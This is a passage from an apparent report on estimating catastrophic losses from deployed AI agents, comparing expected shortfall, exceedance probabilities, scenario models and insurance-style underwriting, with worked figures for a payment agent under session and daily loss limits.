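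*Expected shortfall* (ES) is the better guide for whoever must pay on the worst days. The company might survive losing $14 million over a year but fail if it lost the same amount in one day. Estimating the ES of daily losses would normally require a model of shared failures, which can't be estimated from 20,000 independent sessions. A daily loss limit removes the need for that model. If the agent can't lose more than $5 million in a day, the daily ES is at most $5 million at every level, regardless of the tail's shape or how closely the failures are linked.

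The *probability of exceeding a fixed catastrophic loss* doesn't require a finite mean and suits cases where any loss above the threshold is unacceptable. With the $10 million session limit, the chance that a session costs more than $1 million is about 1 in 13 million at α = 1.3, 1 in 2.4 million at α = 1.05 and 1 in 840,000 at α = 0.9, or roughly 0.6, 3 and 9 such losses a year. An evaluator who distrusts the Pareto model can instead count the sessions that exceed the threshold. If none of the 20,000 does, the probability is below about 1 in 6,700 with 95% confidence, which would still allow about 1,100 such losses a year. Using this criterion makes the limits of the test clear. However, the probability doesn't change if a developer reduces a possible loss from $1 billion to $2 million, so the criterion works best with several thresholds.

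Of the four approaches, only *scenario models* can assess an accident with no precedent. Touzet and colleagues recommend tracing each step from a hazard to a harm, then having experts estimate the probability and severity of each step, stating their uncertainty and how the steps are linked. The experts' past accuracy should also be taken into account. For a pathogen or an attack on a power grid, this analysis is more informative than a refusal rate because it shows which step matters most and where a safeguard would help.

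Terrorism insurance offers a precedent for estimating losses from events that have never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes a request for American insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb under the terrorism insurance program. The scenario specifies 15,000 curies of cesium-137, a particular corner in Atlanta and the wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues want teams to write AI catastrophe scenarios in similar detail and separate teams of underwriters to price them, repeatedly. Each round would identify some events that no one had imagined. An estimate based only on past losses gives events that haven't happened a probability of zero, whether or not anyone has imagined them. The researchers also expect the detail to restrain exaggerated fears, because a vague disaster is easier to believe in than one whose every step must be plausible.

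The probabilities are opinions, and experts may disagree widely. Suppose they consider an attack that redirects every payment the agent makes in a day, at a cost of $200 million under the $10,000 session limit. One expert puts the chance at 1 in 100 per year and another at 1 in 10,000, so the expected annual loss is either $2 million or $20,000. Testing independent sessions won't settle the disagreement. With the $5 million daily limit, the expected annual loss falls to either $50,000 or $500, and the company can approve the agent without deciding who is right. No such limit exists for a pathogen, and a hundredfold disagreement about its probability is also a hundredfold disagreement about expected harm. Srivastava's rule for severe or irreversible consequences is that a favorable expected loss can't replace a missing stress scenario, and that the question stays unresolved until someone has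 assessed one.
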